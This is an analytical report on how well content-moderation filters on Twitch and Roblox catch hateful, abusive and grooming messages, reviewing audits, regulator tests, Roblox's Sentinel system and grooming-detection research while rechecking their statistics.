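The most serious objection to both audits is that their test sentences may not resemble chat. ToxiGen's statements average 18 words in the sample that Hartmann and colleagues used, and the texts in Civil Comments average 48, far more than a typical line of game chat. DynaHate and ToxiGen also contain text designed to be difficult.

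A rough calculation shows how much the choice of messages matters. Let s be the share of hateful messages that contain a slur in its normal spelling. If a filter catches all of those and 7% of the others, as the Twitch tests suggest, its recall is

s + 0.07 × (1 − s).

If half of a channel's hateful messages contain such slurs, recall is about 54%, and if nine in ten do, it is about 91%. So the audit's 22% could be far too low for a channel where most abuse is crude. But users can also put spaces between a slur's letters. If nine in ten hateful messages contain slurs, but half of those slurs are spaced out this way and the filter catches only 22% of the altered ones, recall falls from 91% to 56%.

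Some of the labels are also doubtful. Shukla and colleagues chose their ToxiGen examples by the type of prompt that produced them and a classifier's score, without having people check each one. Hartmann and colleagues used examples that people had checked, then reread 1,086 texts that the services had missed. They thought that between 7% and 12% of each service's misses were not hateful. Correcting those labels would lower the miss rates only modestly. Shukla and colleagues also gave seven language models Twitch's guidelines and a sample of 10,000 messages, and the models did better than AutoMod. Many of the messages were therefore recognisable as hateful, though some of these models might be too slow or expensive for live chat.

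Streamers can adjust AutoMod's settings, but raising the filter level made little difference on the Implicit Hate Corpus, where recall rose from 5.3% at the lowest active level to 6.4% at the maximum. They can also switch on the filters for swearing, sexual content and aggression, which were not part of the main test. The swearing filter would have helped little, because about 90% of the missed messages that the researchers analysed contained no swear words. The aggression filter might have caught more. Streamers can also block extra terms and appoint human moderators, so some messages that AutoMod misses will not stay visible for long. According to Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven*, a Twitch representative said that over 80% of channels use AutoMod, but that figure does not show which settings they choose.

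The settings matter more for some of the commercial services. Perspective missed 75% of hateful ToxiGen texts at the threshold used in the audit. Its AUC was 83%, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of them but also raised more false alarms. Google's AUC on HateXplain was only 52%, so no threshold would have made its scores useful there.

Both audits also sent almost all their texts one at a time. In one small test of conversational context, Shukla and colleagues sent 100 hateful posts, of which AutoMod blocked 35, and then sent them again with 100 harmless posts mixed in. AutoMod blocked the same 35, and the researchers concluded that it does not consider earlier messages. But the harmless posts were unrelated to the hateful ones, so even a filter that read the whole chat would have had no basis for changing its decisions. A better test would send the same line after two different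 conversations, which neither audit did.

The audits also measured only decisions about messages, but platforms can act against accounts too. Twitch repeatedly banned the researchers' bots, so the researchers had to create 30 accounts to finish. They suspect that anti-fraud measures caused the bans. Whatever the reason, someone who sends a lot of abuse from one account may lose that account even if most of the messages get through.

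Shukla and colleagues told Twitch about their findings before publication but report no reply. Hartmann and colleagues report no response from the five providers, but they quote some of the providers' existing advice. Google warns customers in its documentation that they "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy". Jigsaw discourages fully automatic moderation and recommends human oversight. The companies may have changed their systems since the tests, so the error rates may be out of date.

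### Regulators' tests of who can contact a child

Regulators have tested whether platforms keep adult strangers away from children, which is a different question from whether a filter recognises harmful text, though news reports can easily blur the two. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, began pressing Roblox on the issue before its 2026 tests. eSafety's *Roblox commits to lift game to protect kids from online grooming* describes measures the company promised in September 2025, including private accounts by default for under-16s and tools to stop adults contacting them without a parent's consent. In February 2026, eSafety announced in *Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming* that it would test the promised measures directly.

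In August 2026, eSafety published four findings:

- Adults could send connection requests to young Australian children without a parent's or carer's consent.
- Adults and children could read and answer one another's posts on forums outside the games, also without consent.
- Anyone on Roblox could see a child's connections.
- Anyone could see a child's profile, including interests and account name, and the child had no way to restrict this.

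Reuters' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026) summarised the tests as finding that adult strangers could still contact children. That is accurate, but it is evidence about contact settings. The last two findings concern privacy. None of the four includes a message that a text filter should have stopped, so all of them could be true even if Roblox's filter had worked perfectly. The forum finding comes closest, because adults and children could exchange text there, but eSafety did not report what the testers wrote or whether Roblox hid any of it.

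Contact settings still affect how much a filter has to do. If an adult stranger can't contact a child, the filter never has to classify the stranger's question as friendly or dangerous.

The findings don't give a failure rate for contact settings either, because eSafety did not report how many accounts it used or attempts it made. A regulator could measure both kinds of failure with the same accounts. It could register one as an adult and another as a child, record whether they can connect, and then send prepared conversations between them. No real child would see the messages, and the conversations could be long enough to test what the Twitch audit could not.

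Roblox maintained it was meeting its legal obligations. The Nightly's *Anika Wells puts Roblox on notice over child safety* (2026) quotes a spokesman as saying the company had delivered on its commitments of the previous 12 months. Roblox had introduced new accounts for under-16s in Australia in May. eSafety said only that it had tested the platform "earlier this year", so some of the tests may predate that change.

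Roblox nevertheless gave the regulator an undertaking that a court can enforce. It agreed to stop adults from contacting children they don't know unless a parent consents, to make children's accounts private by default and to tell users the outcome of their complaints. It had three months to make the changes. Roblox must also hire an independent auditor to assess how well its safety measures work, the first such requirement under Australia's Online Safety Act. In its announcement, the regulator named age estimation as part of the audit but did not mention text filtering, so it is unclear whether the auditor will measure how many harmful messages the filter misses.

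## The audit of two million Roblox messages

Researchers can record what real users write, instead of sending prepared messages, and look for harmful messages that the filter left visible. Kaushik, Hasan and two colleagues at the University of Arizona did this in May 2026, in what they describe as the first independent study of how well Roblox's chat filter works.

### Recording chat from the screen

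Roblox gives outsiders no way to download chat, so the researchers joined four popular games, Brookhaven RP, Adopt Me!, Royale High and Berry Avenue RP, and recorded the chat window on video. They used public servers, each of which runs one copy of a game, with player limits ranging from 15 to 48. They recorded every game in two age settings, 9+ and 13+, and collected 336 hours of video at various times in 2024 and 2025. A script pressed keys to keep Roblox from removing them for inactivity, and reconnected every hour to reach many different servers. Roblox filters chat before displaying it, so the video shows roughly what an ordinary player would have seen.

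Text-recognition software then transcribed the video. The chat window is transparent, so the moving game behind it made many lines hard to read. The researchers gave the software several versions of each frame, some with the background removed, and kept only high-confidence transcriptions. To test the method, they transcribed two hours of video by hand, which yielded 10,731 messages. The software recovered 91.8% of them, compared with 71.1% when it used only versions that kept the background.

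This percentage measures the transcription, not Roblox's filter, and it leaves out any lines the software invented. The recovered text was 97.4% similar to the hand transcription, or roughly one wrong character in 40. Both these errors and young children's own spelling mistakes can make an ordinary word look like a deliberate misspelling.

Kaushik and Hasan report a dataset of 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users, but the figures for the four games in the first version of their paper add up to 1,941,005 messages. The difference of 99,834 is close to the number of messages they labelled by hand, about 99,800, so they may have counted those messages twice.

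### Fifty-line conversations and the choice of model

The researchers divided the chat into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines, which they call conversations. At the average rate in the recordings, 50 lines took just over half a minute. Each block mixes the messages of everyone on the server, so it may contain pieces of several unrelated exchanges. A block gives much more context than a single message, but if a stranger spent an hour winning a child's trust, their messages would be spread over many blocks.

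Two annotators labelled 2,000 randomly chosen conversations. They judged 287 of the 1,967 English conversations unsafe (14.6%). The researchers used the labelled set to compare four language models, which they ran on their own computers so that no children's chat went to an outside company. They tested each model with instructions alone and with a few worked examples added.

| Model | Worked examples | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
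|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 73.5% | 26.1% | 38.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 71.4% | 31.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-4 | No | 40.1% | 32.1% | 35.7% |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 42.2% | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama 4 | No | 81.5% | 17.3% | 28.5% |
| Llama 4 | Yes | 59.6% | 22.6% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B | No | 46.3% | 20.3% | 28.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 86.4% | 18.6% | 30.7% |

These scores are low. Flagging every conversation would give an F1 score of about 25%, and some of the models did only slightly better. The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, and gave it worked examples. In the test it caught 205 of the 287 unsafe conversations. It also flagged about 437 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. That was tolerable for the audit because people would check a sample of the flags.

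The true recall may be a little lower than 71.4%. The researchers chose the worked examples by studying the models' mistakes on the labelled conversations, and they don't say that they then tested the models on different conversations.

The test also shows how hard the task was for models of that generation. This one didn't have to respond in real time and could read 50 lines at once, yet it missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations and flagged about a quarter of the safe ones. Newer models would probably do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a large model with more context will solve the problem.

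### What stayed visible

The chosen model labelled 36,857 conversations, 5,208 of them as "Absolutely UNSAFE". The researchers sorted these 5,208 into categories using keywords in the model's explanations. Within each category, they read randomly chosen conversations from each game and age setting until they stopped finding new kinds of violation. They read 440 and confirmed 322, or 73%.

| Category | Flagged | Read | Confirmed |
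|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 1,425 | 40 | 32 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,350 | 60 | 51 |
| Grooming | 1,255 | 80 | 54 |
| Sexual content | 1,231 | 80 | 39 |
| Threats and violence | 923 | 60 | 49 |
| Hate speech | 273 | 40 | 29 |
| Self-harm | 192 | 20 | 14 |
| Requests for personal information | 91 | 20 | 17 |
| Directing users off the platform | 40 | 40 | 37 |

A conversation can belong to several categories. This report corrects the number of conversations read in two of them. The paper gives 120 for self-harm and 37 for directing users off the platform, but the confirmed and rejected conversations add up to 20 and 40 respectively, and only those figures produce the total of 440.

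The conversations the researchers classed as grooming included questions about age and location, proposals to meet in person, invitations to other apps and pressure to send intimate pictures. Sexual content ranged from propositions to role-play that became more explicit line by line. The bullying often included racist abuse, and Roblox sometimes hid one word of an insult but left the surrounding lines, which made the meaning plain. Players also described violence in detail, said they wanted to die and named their TikTok or YouTube accounts. One player gave away somebody else's password.

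Some players had adapted to the filter. The researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages Roblox had repeatedly masked, and found that these users reworded blocked text or split it over several lines. A filter that scores each line separately is unlikely to catch a split message, because no single line contains all of it.

Kaushik and Hasan's counts don't support their conclusion that grooming dominates the harmful behaviour. Grooming has the most confirmed conversations partly because the researchers read more of that category than of most others before they stopped finding new patterns. If the confirmation rates in the table hold for all the flagged conversations, there were about 1,150 cases of bullying, 1,140 of profanity and 850 of grooming.

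The grooming label is also uncertain, because nobody knows how old the players were or what they intended. The model's instructions listed questions about age or birthday as a grooming behaviour, but children who meet in a game ask each other these all the time. In one conversation, a player gives a house number and describes the cars outside, and another player wants to meet that day. Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words* presents this as a player disclosing a home address, and other lines in the conversation suggest that this is right. But Brookhaven and Berry Avenue are role-playing games in which players have houses and cars, so these two could have been talking about the game, like Ana and Ben in the harmless version of their exchange.

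### A "lower bound" that includes false alarms

The model missed many unsafe conversations and also flagged some harmless ones. Kaushik and Hasan describe their findings as a lower bound on the amount of unsafe chat because of the missed conversations, but the false flags raise the count. If 73% of the 5,208 high-confidence flags were correct, about 3,800 of those conversations were unsafe, or roughly 10% of everything the model labelled. This makes 3,800 a better lower bound than 5,208.

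The hand-labelled sample gives a more direct estimate because it was random and people, not the model, judged every conversation in it. They found 14.6% unsafe, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. That share implies about 5,400 unsafe conversations among the 36,857 that the model labelled. The model's count of 5,208 is close to that estimate only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

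The paper's introduction overstates the number of unsafe conversations as 7,254. That figure is the printed total for the categories, which counts a conversation once for each category it belongs to. The individual category counts add up to only 6,780.

Comparing the two rounds of human review suggests that the 73% may be too high. In the random sample, 32% of the conversations that the model did not call "Absolutely SAFE" were unsafe. At that rate, about 3,840 of the 12,023 such conversations in the full dataset should be unsafe. If 73% of the high-confidence flags were unsafe, they would account for about 3,800 of these, leaving almost none among the other 6,815 conversations. Those would then be safer than the conversations that the model called absolutely safe, about 6% of which were unsafe. The reviewers may have been more willing to call a conversation unsafe when they knew that the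 model had flagged it, or their sample of flagged conversations may have contained unusually clear cases by chance.

The "unsafe" label covers a lot of mild material. The model's instructions put "damn" and "hell" in the most serious class, even "without harmful context", and listed talk about being gay or lesbian as an example of unsafe sexual content. The model was also supposed to focus on intent rather than isolated words, which is hard to reconcile with the rule about swearing. The researchers' examples of self-harm include "HELP IM DYING", which in a game may simply mean that a character is dying. A filter that passes such messages may be working as intended. The estimate that one conversation in seven is unsafe therefore doesn't mean that one in seven is dangerous, and the researchers did not grade the 287 by severity.

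### Why no miss rate follows

The audit can't supply a false negative rate, because two of the numbers it depends on are unknown. Let M be the number of harmful lines that stayed visible, B the number of masked lines and c the share of masked lines that were really harmful. The false negative rate is

M / (M + c × B).

Roblox masked about 88,700 lines (B). The researchers could not measure the share of those masks that were correct (c), because the masked words are unreadable. They also did not measure how many harmful lines Roblox missed (M), because they counted unsafe conversations instead of lines. If their random sample is representative, about 5,700 of the 38,856 conversations were unsafe. If each of those contained one unmasked harmful line and every mask was correct, Roblox missed 6% of harmful lines. If each contained ten and half the masks were false alarms, it missed 56%. The recordings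 are consistent with either figure.

Kaushik and Hasan write that the filter "grossly fails" to detect harm that emerges over a conversation. They found many such failures, and a parent might reasonably think even a few are too many. But they cannot say what share of this harm the filter stopped.

The same problem affects Roblox's best-known figure. In November 2026, Al Shouk was still reporting that the company can detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English chat. The flagged conversations in the last two rows of the table imply at most about 114 real cases. If each contained one attempt that the filter missed, a filter with 98% recall would have blocked 49 times as many, or about 5,600, which is only 6% of the masked lines. The audit is therefore consistent with the 98% figure but doesn't confirm it, because the masked lines might contain far fewer than 5,600 attempts,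 and the model may have classified many other missed attempts as grooming.

### What a phrase-level mask can prove

In one of the racist exchanges, the last message ends in a mask that seems to cover three words. Kaushik and Hasan take this as a sign that Roblox uses AI to understand context rather than relying purely on keywords. Because most of the exchange stayed visible, they conclude that the AI is inconsistent.

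The mask is some evidence that the filter wasn't using a list of single banned words, because one of the three hidden words appears to be one character long, and few lists would ban a word that short. But a list of banned phrases could produce the same mask, as could a model that tags each word. The gaps between the hidden words may also be inexact, because the transcription software often misread hash signs as the letter H or the number 4.

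Masking several words at once also doesn't seem to have been typical. The researchers counted 152,785 masked pieces of text, about 1.7 per masked line, with an average length of six or seven characters, so most masked lines had probably lost only a word or two. A word list would produce this pattern, but so would many other designs.

The document the researchers cite, Roblox's 2020 post about its BERT classifier, does not settle the question either. That classifier almost certainly used only the context within each message. Such a filter could hide an insult made up of harmless words and still ignore all earlier messages.

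The visible lines that appeared before the hostility became clear can't count against the filter, because even one that read the whole conversation would have had no reason to hide them. The later racist lines are better evidence, since they suggest that the filter either did not receive the earlier messages or gave them too little weight. They don't show that it was inconsistent, because a filter that judged every line separately by the same rule would have left the same kind of gaps.

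Repeated messages can't resolve this, although the recordings must contain thousands of them. Once a line is masked, nobody can tell whether Roblox allowed the same line in another conversation.

### Four masked lines in a hundred

The recordings can be compared with another of Roblox's claims. According to the paper's totals, 88,273 of 2,040,839 lines (4.3%) were at least partly masked. The figures for the separate games add up to 88,723 masked lines, so someone probably swapped two digits. They also add up to fewer lines overall, which raises the masked share to 4.6%. The share ranged from 3.0% in Adopt Me! to 6.3% in Berry Avenue. The true shares may be higher, because the researchers ignored masks of one or two characters, which they could not identify reliably.

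Roblox, by contrast, reported detecting violations in as little as 0.01% of what users posted between February and December 2024. The masked share in the recordings is more than 400 times as large. Roblox's percentage covers images, audio and voice as well as text from the whole platform, but that can't explain much of the gap. By mid-2025, users were sending 6.1 billion chat messages a day and uploading only millions of other items, so chat must make up most of the total.

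The four games may have more swearing than the rest of Roblox, but they are unlikely to have 400 times as much. More likely, Roblox does not count every masked line as a detected violation. Its European figures also suggest this. Roblox reported 2.56 million moderation measures on its own initiative in the EU in 2025, including 1.96 million removals of content. If the filter masked 4.3% of all chat worldwide, it would mask about 260 million lines a day, a hundred times the EU's total for the whole year. The EU total could include European users' masked lines only if those users sent a tiny share of Roblox's messages.

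If masked lines don't count as violations, the 0.01% figure is consistent with the live filter running at the 1% false positive rate used in Roblox's own test. At that rate, more than a fifth of the masks in the recordings could be false alarms.

Players' ages also affect the masked share. Roblox tells parents that its filters are stricter for users under 13 and also block slang and anything that might identify a child. The researchers recorded both age settings but did not publish separate masking rates, which would have shown whether the stricter rules made a visible difference.

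### Players who kept chatting

Roblox promises in *Safety tools* that a user who repeatedly tries to send forbidden messages will get a warning, and that further violations will lead to temporary blocks, suspensions or bans. In its European report for 2024, the company also says that repeated violations may bring harsher penalties. Yet the researchers studied 94 users who each had at least seven messages masked, and these users sent an average of 134 messages in the recordings. One player sent 11 messages, and Roblox masked all or part of each.

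Kaushik and Hasan infer that Roblox mostly judges messages without considering how the sender has behaved. That could be true of the chat filter but not of Roblox's moderation as a whole. The account that recorded the chat could not see whether players received warnings, and a suspended player would have looked the same as one who had logged off. In the EU alone, Roblox reported 420,315 account suspensions and 178,933 terminations on its own initiative in 2025, though it does not say how many followed masked chat.

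The researchers also chose users who had many masked messages. Anyone Roblox removed after three or four could not have qualified, so the sample favours people Roblox did not stop early. The sample still shows that seven masked messages were not always enough for Roblox to stop someone from chatting, though the company doesn't disclose how many it takes.

Some of the recordings predate the real-time warnings that Roblox introduced in May 2025, so they don't reflect any effect of those warnings. Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior* describes a study that one of the university's researchers conducted with Roblox. In the study, longer suspensions made users less likely to offend again. A filter that misses some messages does less harm if the company removes persistent offenders quickly, but chat recordings are a poor way to check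 whether it does.

### What has changed since the recordings

All the recordings predate two major changes. Since January 2026, users have had to pass a facial age check before they can chat. Roblox told Ofcom in a letter that children aged 9 to 12 can now chat only with under-16s and trusted friends, while those aged 16 and 17 can chat with people aged 13 to 24. Under-9s have chat turned off by default. If the checks work, they should prevent many conversations between children and adult strangers, but do much less about bullying, swearing and self-harm, which also occur among children of the same age. The recordings don't include the players' ages, so nobody can calculate how many of the unsafe conversations the new rules would have prevented. Roblox also said in the letter that it was still assessing the effect of the checks.

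The other change, the March 2026 cascade, should help with altered spellings, one of the weaknesses the researchers found. It should help less with messages split across several lines, unless the smaller models flag at least one line as suspicious and the larger model also receives the others.

A filter can change within months, even without a major announcement. *Four months on* describes how testers from Revealing Reality, a British research company, returned to Roblox and thought the chat filtering had become noticeably stricter. They did not measure the difference, but their impression is a reason not to assume that recordings from 2024 and 2025 show how the filter works in December 2026.

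Roblox does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Kaushik and Hasan wrote that they were still sending the company their findings, and the Help Net Security article includes no response from it. The closest thing to a reply is an older, more general statement from August 2025, when Roblox (2025) responded to a lawsuit by Louisiana's attorney general by saying that "no system is perfect and bad actors adapt to evade detection". If Roblox keeps the original text of the messages it masks, it could have independent reviewers label a random sample of masked and visible lines from the same four games. The reviewers could then estimate both numbers missing from the audit and use them to estimate the false negative rate.

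## Grooming and detection over many messages

Grooming means building a child's trust in order to exploit the child sexually. Many of the messages are friendly, and the harm depends on their sequence, the ages of the two people and what the sender wants. Independent reviewers who labelled a random sample of Roblox's chat line by line would therefore miss much of the grooming in it. Similarly, a filter that checks one message at a time can classify almost every line correctly and still let the grooming continue.

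According to Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), grooming conversations often start with an exchange of personal information and the building of trust, and are difficult to detect in this phase. Later, the adult tries to get the child used to sexual topics and to isolate the child. The early questions, such as "how old are you" and "where are you from", are ones that two 12-year-olds might ask each other in any game. A filter has its best chance of recognising the later messages, but by then the child may trust the sender.

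### How weak signals add up

One such question is very weak evidence that someone is a groomer, but many of them together can be strong evidence. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is a groomer, and that a groomer is 1.5 times as likely as an ordinary user to send each of a series of messages. Before the first message, the odds that the sender is a groomer are 1 to 9,999. By Bayes' rule, each message multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after n messages they are

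1.5ⁿ / 9,999.

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Messages | Probability that the sender is a groomer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 5 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 29 | 93% |

If a filter judges each message separately and then forgets it, its estimate stays at 0.015% however long the conversation lasts.

The calculation assumes that the messages are independent, meaning that once we know whether someone is a groomer, knowing one of their messages doesn't help predict the next. But real messages are often related. A sociable child who asks everyone's age will probably also ask where they live and which school they go to. If 20 messages contain only as much evidence as five independent ones, the probability that this child is a groomer is 0.08% instead of 25%, so a system that assumed independence would overstate it by a factor of more than 300. Dependence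 can also make a system understate the risk, because "Are your parents home" and "don't tell anyone we talk" may be far more worrying together than their separate scores suggest.

The result also depends heavily on the ratio of 1.5, which nobody knows precisely. The probability after 20 messages is 8% with a ratio of 1.4 and 55% with a ratio of 1.6.

Ordinary messages are evidence too. Suppose that 15% of a groomer's messages are suspicious, compared with 10% of an ordinary user's. The ratio for a suspicious message is 1.5, as before, but the ratio for any other message is 85/90, or about 0.94. Someone who sent 20 suspicious messages and 80 others would then have a 0.3% chance of being a groomer. A system that counted only the suspicious messages would put the chance at 25%, and would also overestimate it for anyone else who chats a lot.

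### How Sentinel scores a user

Sentinel, the system Roblox has run since late 2024 to find grooming, combines weak signals differently, using two collections of example messages. One comes from users with a long record of good behaviour, and the other contains about 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment. Sentinel stores each example as an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.

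Roblox explains that Sentinel captures chat in one-minute snapshots and turns each message into a vector. It compares that vector with its collections of safe and harmful examples using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A message scores higher the closer it is to the harmful examples relative to the safe ones. Sentinel ignores messages that don't clearly resemble either collection. In Roblox's example, "Hey, how are you?" matches the safe collection and "Where are you from?" matches the harmful one. Sentinel refers a user to a human reviewer for a continued pattern of such questions, but not for a single one.

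To find a pattern, Sentinel looks at the scores of a user's recent messages. Their average would be a poor guide, because a groomer can hide a few revealing messages among many harmless ones. Sentinel therefore calculates skewness, which measures how lopsided a set of scores is. For scores x with mean m and standard deviation s, it is the average of

((x − m) / s)³.

Cubing makes a few unusually high scores count heavily. Suppose 18 of a user's 20 messages score 0 and two score 1. The average is only 0.1, but the skewness is 2.7. Someone who sends 200 messages with the same proportion of high scores also has a skewness of 2.7, so Sentinel doesn't treat people as suspicious just because they send a lot of messages.

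But skewness falls to zero if ten of the 20 messages score 1, even though this user is more worrying than the other one. Roblox says Sentinel also flags users whose messages strongly resemble the harmful examples overall, and that rule would have to catch this user.

Skewness also stays the same if the messages are shuffled, so it can't detect the "progressions" of harmful conversations that Roblox says Sentinel learns. Any information about order would have to come from within the snippets that Sentinel compares. The published code, Roblox's *Sentinel* (2025), takes a list of one person's recent messages, without the replies or anyone's age. Roblox's internal version may use more.

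When Sentinel flags a user, a trained analyst reviews the case. Roblox says these analysts are typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts. Their decisions help update the example collections. Because people check the flags, Roblox designed the published version to favour recall over precision, accepting some false positives.

This feedback could leave gaps because the harmful collection contains only conversations Roblox has already discovered. A style of grooming that has always escaped notice won't be in it. Roblox says the comparison generalises to new patterns, but has not published a test of how well. ROOST reports that version 2.0 includes tools for evaluating Sentinel on a platform's own labelled data, and shows reviewers what caused a flag. Other platforms could use the evaluation tools to measure recall if they have enough known cases.

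### What 1,200 reports can and cannot show

In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. If most of those reports were sound, the system found many people whom message filters had not stopped. But the count does not establish Sentinel's recall, the share of all groomers it detects, because nobody knows how many it missed. The reports could cover most of the cases or only a small fraction of them.

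Roblox also says that 35% of the cases it detected in that period were due to this proactive approach. Together, the two figures would imply about 3,400 cases in six months. Yet Roblox (2025) submitted 24,522 reports to NCMEC in 2024, or about 12,000 every six months, and more than twice as many in 2025. "Cases" must therefore mean something narrower than everything Roblox reports, or many of the cases that Sentinel found did not lead to a report. Kaufman, the company's chief safety officer, later said that its algorithms flag 75% of what it sends to NCMEC without a user report, according to S&P Global. That is also a share of the cases Roblox found, so it doesn't show how many it missed either.

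The number of reports also depends on what the law and the company treat as reportable. In an April letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, Roblox (2026) wrote that merely suggesting a move to another platform would likely not be reportable, although it breaks Roblox's rules. A groomer who did only that on Roblox could then abuse a child elsewhere without adding to the number of reports. A month later, Roblox (2026) told Grassley that it had changed its reporting threshold to send fewer reports that investigators could not act on, so the number of reports could now fall even if Sentinel caught just as many groomers.

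Large counts can also consist mostly of useless reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's complaints about eight companies. Amazon AI Services submitted more than 1.1 million reports in 2025, and police could not act on any of them because the reports lacked information about locations and suspects.

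In sadistic online exploitation, groups pressure children into acts such as harming themselves. NCMEC complained that Roblox submitted an "extremely low ratio" of reports about this abuse compared with the number NCMEC received from the public. This suggests that Roblox misses many cases or does not report them. Roblox replied that NCMEC had given it only the number of public reports, without account names, so it could not check whether the abuse had taken place on its platform.

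With account names, Roblox could roughly estimate its recall. Suppose the public reported 500 accounts that investigators confirmed as abusive, and Roblox had already flagged 200 of them before it received the names. Its recall on those accounts would be 40%. The estimate would apply to all abusive accounts only if the ones the public reported were as easy to detect as the rest. It would also leave out victims who never told anyone. Still, it would be far more informative than a count of Roblox's own reports. According to Roblox's May letter, NCMEC is working on a way to share account names with platforms.

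### What early-detection research has measured

To measure recall, researchers need conversations known to be grooming, and few are available. Most studies use PAN-12, a dataset from a 2012 competition to identify sexual predators in chat. Its grooming conversations come from Perverted Justice, a website that published chats between predators and adults who posed as children to catch them. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) describes how the dataset combines these with other chats, including cybersex between adults. Most competitors first identified suspicious conversations and then worked out which participant was the predator.

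*Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025) notes that chats with decoys posing as children lack some features of real grooming, such as overt persuasion and sexual extortion. One likely reason is that a decoy wants to keep the adult talking, whereas a real child may refuse or stop answering. The harmless examples often come from chatrooms for strangers rather than from conversations between friends or relatives. *Effectiveness of machine learning methods in detecting grooming*, a review of the field, also points out that the chats date from before 2012 and that only a few studies have used data from other sources.

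Most early work analysed finished conversations, which helps prosecutors but comes too late for the child. Vogt and colleagues tried to detect grooming while the chat is still going on. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of their method for comparison. In this version, a BERT model reads a window of 50 messages that moves forward as the chat continues. The system raises an alarm when the number of suspicious windows among the last ten passes a threshold of five. Requiring several suspicious windows reduces false alarms but delays the warning.

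To reward early warnings, researchers multiply the F1 score by a measure of speed. If a warning comes after l messages, its penalty is

−1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(l − 1))),

where p determines how fast the penalty grows. A warning after the first message has no penalty, and the penalty approaches 1 as the delay increases. Speed is one minus the median penalty across the grooming chats that the system caught. Suppose p is 0.011, so that the penalty reaches one half after about 100 messages. A system with an F1 score of 0.9 that typically warns after 200 messages would get about 0.18. One with an F1 score of only 0.6 that typically warns after 50 would get about 0.44.

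Because the score uses the median delay, a system could warn very late in almost half of the chats it catches without lowering its score. A platform would also want to know how many children had agreed to meet the adult before the warning.

An and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties, to train a model to decide after each message whether to keep reading or raise an alarm. The model received a larger reward for raising an alarm early at a risky message, a penalty for raising one at a harmless message, and the largest penalty for reaching the end of a grooming chat without raising one. They report that the model significantly outperformed earlier methods.

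The definition of a risky message limits what this result means. An and colleagues used labels that divide a predator's messages into stages, and they counted sexual topics and attempts to meet as risky. They did not count the exchange of personal information, because ordinary conversations contain it too. An alarm during that exchange is therefore scored as an error, even if the other person is a groomer. This choice reduces false alarms, but it also trains the model not to raise an alarm while a child says where he lives. "Early" detection therefore means detection early in the sexual part of the conversation, which is not necessarily before the child is in danger.

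Another problem is the length of the test chats. The 69 grooming chats in the test set averaged 2,050 messages, while the 11,733 harmless ones averaged 36 because the dataset's creators cut them at pauses and changes of topic. If every window has to be full, a system that needs five suspicious windows of 50 messages can't raise an alarm before message 54. Many of the harmless chats would end before then, so they couldn't cause a false alarm whatever they contained. Real friends can exchange thousands of messages, which gives a monitor many more chances to raise a false alarm.

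With only 69 grooming chats, the estimates of recall are also imprecise. If a system caught 55 of them, or 80%, its true recall could plausibly be from about 69% to 88%, even on chats of the same kind.

PII Classifier v2 can take roughly 50 short lines at once, which is about 2.4% of a 2,050-message conversation. However, conversation lengths vary enormously, and chats in games may be shorter.

Newer language models don't solve these problems with the data. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* compares a small Llama model with older classifiers, but on the same PAN-12 chats. The Perverted Justice conversations have been on the public web for years, so some of them may also have been in a language model's pretraining data, which would inflate its results. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) argues that labelling a whole chat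 as grooming or not does little to help prevention. It also warns that models trained on sting operations may generalise badly, because real victims, police officers and decoys use different language.

In *Enhanced Online Grooming Detection Employing Context Determination and Message-Level Analysis*, Street, Ihianle and colleagues (2024) used transformers to judge from each message whether an adult or a child wrote it. They found that this made grooming detection more robust across datasets. The method could help a platform that doesn't know its users' ages, although an adult who imitates a child well might fool it. In *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, Prosser and Edwards (2024) tested six popular language models for false or overcautious warnings about grooming in conversations between real people. Such tests are essential for any system that monitors every user, since nearly all the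 conversations it reads will be innocent.

No published study has measured how many real groomers a live system such as Sentinel catches, or how early.

### Lawsuits and the Senate hearing

Court cases involve real children instead of decoys, and some may eventually make complete message histories public. By June 2026, Roblox faced more than 150 child-safety lawsuits combined in federal court and scores more in state courts, according to Claims Journal's *Roblox Wants Deluge of Child Sex Abuse Cases Moved Out of Court* (2026). Los Angeles County alleges that Roblox used unfair and deceptive business practices that exposed children to sexual content, exploitation and predators. *LACo Avoids 2 Challenges Against Roblox Over Child Exploitation Claims* (2026) reports that the suit survived two challenges, which allows it to continue but doesn't establish that the allegations are true. Arkansas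 has sued Roblox and Discord, and both companies dispute the allegations, according to Vrbin's *Arkansas sues Roblox and Discord, accusing platforms of putting children at risk* (2026).

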